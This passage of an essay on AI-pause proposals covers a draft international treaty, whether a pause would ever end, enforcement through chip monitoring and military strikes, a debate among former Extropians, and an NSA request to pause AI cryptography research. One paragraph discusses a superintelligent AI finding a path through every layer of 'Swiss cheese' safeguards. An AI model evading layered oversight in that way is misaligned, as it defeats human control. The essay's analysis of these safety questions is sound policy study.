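The drafters also disagree with Bostrom on this point. He would move quickly until a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists and only then pause. They want to stop before anyone trains such a system, because once it exists, or once AI can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people *run* AI as well as how they train it, which would be more intrusive. They also don't trust a short pause in which AI systems solve the alignment problem, because early systems might not be good enough to solve it and systems that were good enough might not be trustworthy. Bostrom's plan is better if researchers would learn much more from studying the dangerous system than from studying its predecessors, but the drafters'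 plan is better if the system is already dangerous while people are studying it.

### Whether a pause would ever end

In a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum essay, "The possibility of an indefinite AI pause", Matthew Barnett warned that a pause could last indefinitely and that this would be much worse than a short one. This is a serious objection for anyone who, like Bostrom, counts a permanent halt as an existential disaster.

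How long a pause is likely to last depends partly on what happens if nobody acts. Suppose that a pause ends only when two governments both want to end it, and that each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wanting to in any given year. The chance that both want to end it in a given year is only 4 per cent, so the pause has about a 29 per cent chance of lasting 30 years (0.96^30). If either government could end it alone, then with the same yearly chances it would have only about an 11 per cent chance of lasting five years (0.64^5).

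Most of the recent proposals use the first kind of rule. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a separate bill to stop the construction of AI data centres. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the moratorium would end only when Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that expressly terminated it. It would therefore continue for as long as Congress failed to agree on such legislation.

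The draft agreement would be even harder to end. It has no expiry date, and amendments need the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could keep the main restrictions in place. Countries may leave with a year's notice, but they would escape hardly any of the restrictions. They must first give up their large collections of AI chips or make them permanently inoperable, and the other members may still use force against them if they try to build superintelligence.

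Scher and colleagues reply that they designed the agreement to *allow* a long halt, and that world leaders could still settle for a shorter one. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially but think it might not be enough. They add that treaties without an expiry date also end in practice. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to give up certain missiles indefinitely, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

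That last example only partly helps them, because it shows that the halt might also collapse too early. A better reply for a transhumanist is that progress could continue under a permanent ban on superintelligence. Scientists could still use specialized AI to develop drugs, and might treat ageing without superintelligence, as Wood hopes. Whether the ban would be an existential disaster then depends on whether people can become posthuman by other means. If they can, a ban that lasts too long would only delay the transformation. Governments could also make a pause less likely to become permanent by having it lapse unless they renew it, though this makes it more likely to end too soon.

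### Whether anyone could enforce it

A pause in one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up.

The treaty's drafters think enforcement is possible because advanced AI requires thousands of expensive, specialized chips that few factories can make. Inspectors would monitor any cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have to open suspected sites within 24 hours. Research is harder to police. The leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to interview and keep track of. But the drafters estimate that millions of people have basic knowledge of AI, and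 a handful of them working on an unfamiliar approach with ordinary computers might escape notice. The treaty would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and they might reveal some of these projects.

A tyrant could also use all this monitoring. The drafters acknowledge the danger but think the present course is worse, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence, perhaps between one and ten people, would have unrivalled power. This comparison holds only if somebody makes superintelligence obedient, which the drafters think unlikely on the present course. If they are right, the main danger of carrying on is extinction, and the risk of tyranny counts mostly against the treaty. Barnett and Scher favour a halt but rate the risk that it would lock in a bad regime as medium.

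As a last resort, the treaty would let members sabotage or bomb facilities in any country trying to build superintelligence. Members would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and why, and stop once the threat was gone. Bostrom proposed something similar for nanotechnology in 2002. The drafters cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But unlike Iran, some of the countries most able to build superintelligence have nuclear weapons.

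Suppose that bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres would certainly stop its AI project but carries a 2 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 2 billion people. The strike then causes 40 million expected deaths, so it saves lives on average only if the project had more than a 0.5 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people. At 10 per cent, the strike is easy to justify, but at 0.1 per cent it is far more dangerous than the project. Intelligence agencies could perhaps find the data centres, but they could not measure that probability. The threat of force may still be useful if it deters governments from cheating, because then no strike is needed.

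### The Extropians meet again

Yudkowsky defended this use of force in January 2026, in an online debate about the future of AI with More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. All four had been prominent on the Extropians list. According to Mindplex, Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. He said he would call the result a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing led to a conventional war.

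Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI could kill people without hating them, just because it had another use for their atoms. He had once promoted "Friendly AI" but now regarded it as a failed project, because developers train systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Others replied that today's language models may only be tools for building something more transparent, in which case the objection to current techniques would not apply to later systems. Mindplex's pro-AI reporter, though, doubted that any sufficiently complex mind can be transparent.

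More stressed the harm done by delay, but the main disagreement about safety was over how good the protection has to be. Yudkowsky's opponents favoured the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard has holes but several layers together stop nearly everything. With five independent safeguards that each catch 90 per cent of failures, only one failure in 100,000 gets through. But if one failure in a hundred involves an AI clever enough to defeat all five at once, at least one in a hundred gets through, a thousand times as many. The model works well for accidents and ordinary criminals. It works for superintelligence only if the holes don't line up, and an AI looking for a way out would search for a path through every layer.

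The participants also discussed a "technological immune system" of defences, such as vaccines against engineered diseases, an idea close to Buterin's d/acc. Scher and colleagues had already rejected relying on such defences. They expect some weapons to remain much cheaper to use than to stop, and think that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may first have the advantage for a dangerous period. Yudkowsky was also sceptical of another suggestion, that people should enhance their own minds and develop alongside AI.

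Vita-More said that the four of them were good people who had known each other for decades and were still "not aligned". They could accept that because none of them could overpower the others.

### Governments and laboratories in December 2026

By early December 2026, neither the American government nor the leading laboratories had adopted a general pause, and Congress had not passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Some of the people running the laboratories have said they would slow down if others did. Senator Bernie Sanders's office collected several such statements when it announced the data-centre bill. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also did. These promises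 commit them to little unless someone arranges for the others to stop, but they suggest that Legg's old worry about losing the race is now a larger obstacle to a pause than any belief that the technology is safe.

The US government has sought a much narrower pause. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work done by a small team that coordinated closely with it. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough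 computing power.

On 4 December, Faisal wrote that neither the agency nor either company had publicly confirmed or denied the request. Two days later, VandeHei reported that it was unclear whether all the laboratories had complied.

The NSA's request is precautionary, since the agency made it before anyone had broken the encryption. It resembles Bostrom's differential technological development more than a ban on AI, because the agency tried to slow one means of attack while publicly warning organizations to improve their defences, and the request covered only cryptography. The evidence came from the laboratories, so officials did not have to guess about a technology that did not exist yet.

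The process was much less open than either principle recommends. The Wingspread participants wanted precautionary decisions to be open and democratic, and More wanted published forecasts and a date for reviewing each decision. Instead, officials and companies negotiated in private for months. interstice (2026), who reposted *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* on the forum LessWrong, highlighted its claim that the agency had also privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. There are good reasons to keep details of an encryption weakness secret, but outsiders then cannot judge whether the danger justified the restriction or tell what would end it.

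Asking several American laboratories to pause together reduces each one's fear of falling behind the others, but it does not stop researchers in other countries. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the laboratories' work and use it to break encryption. A pause would at least reduce the amount of work that could be stolen.
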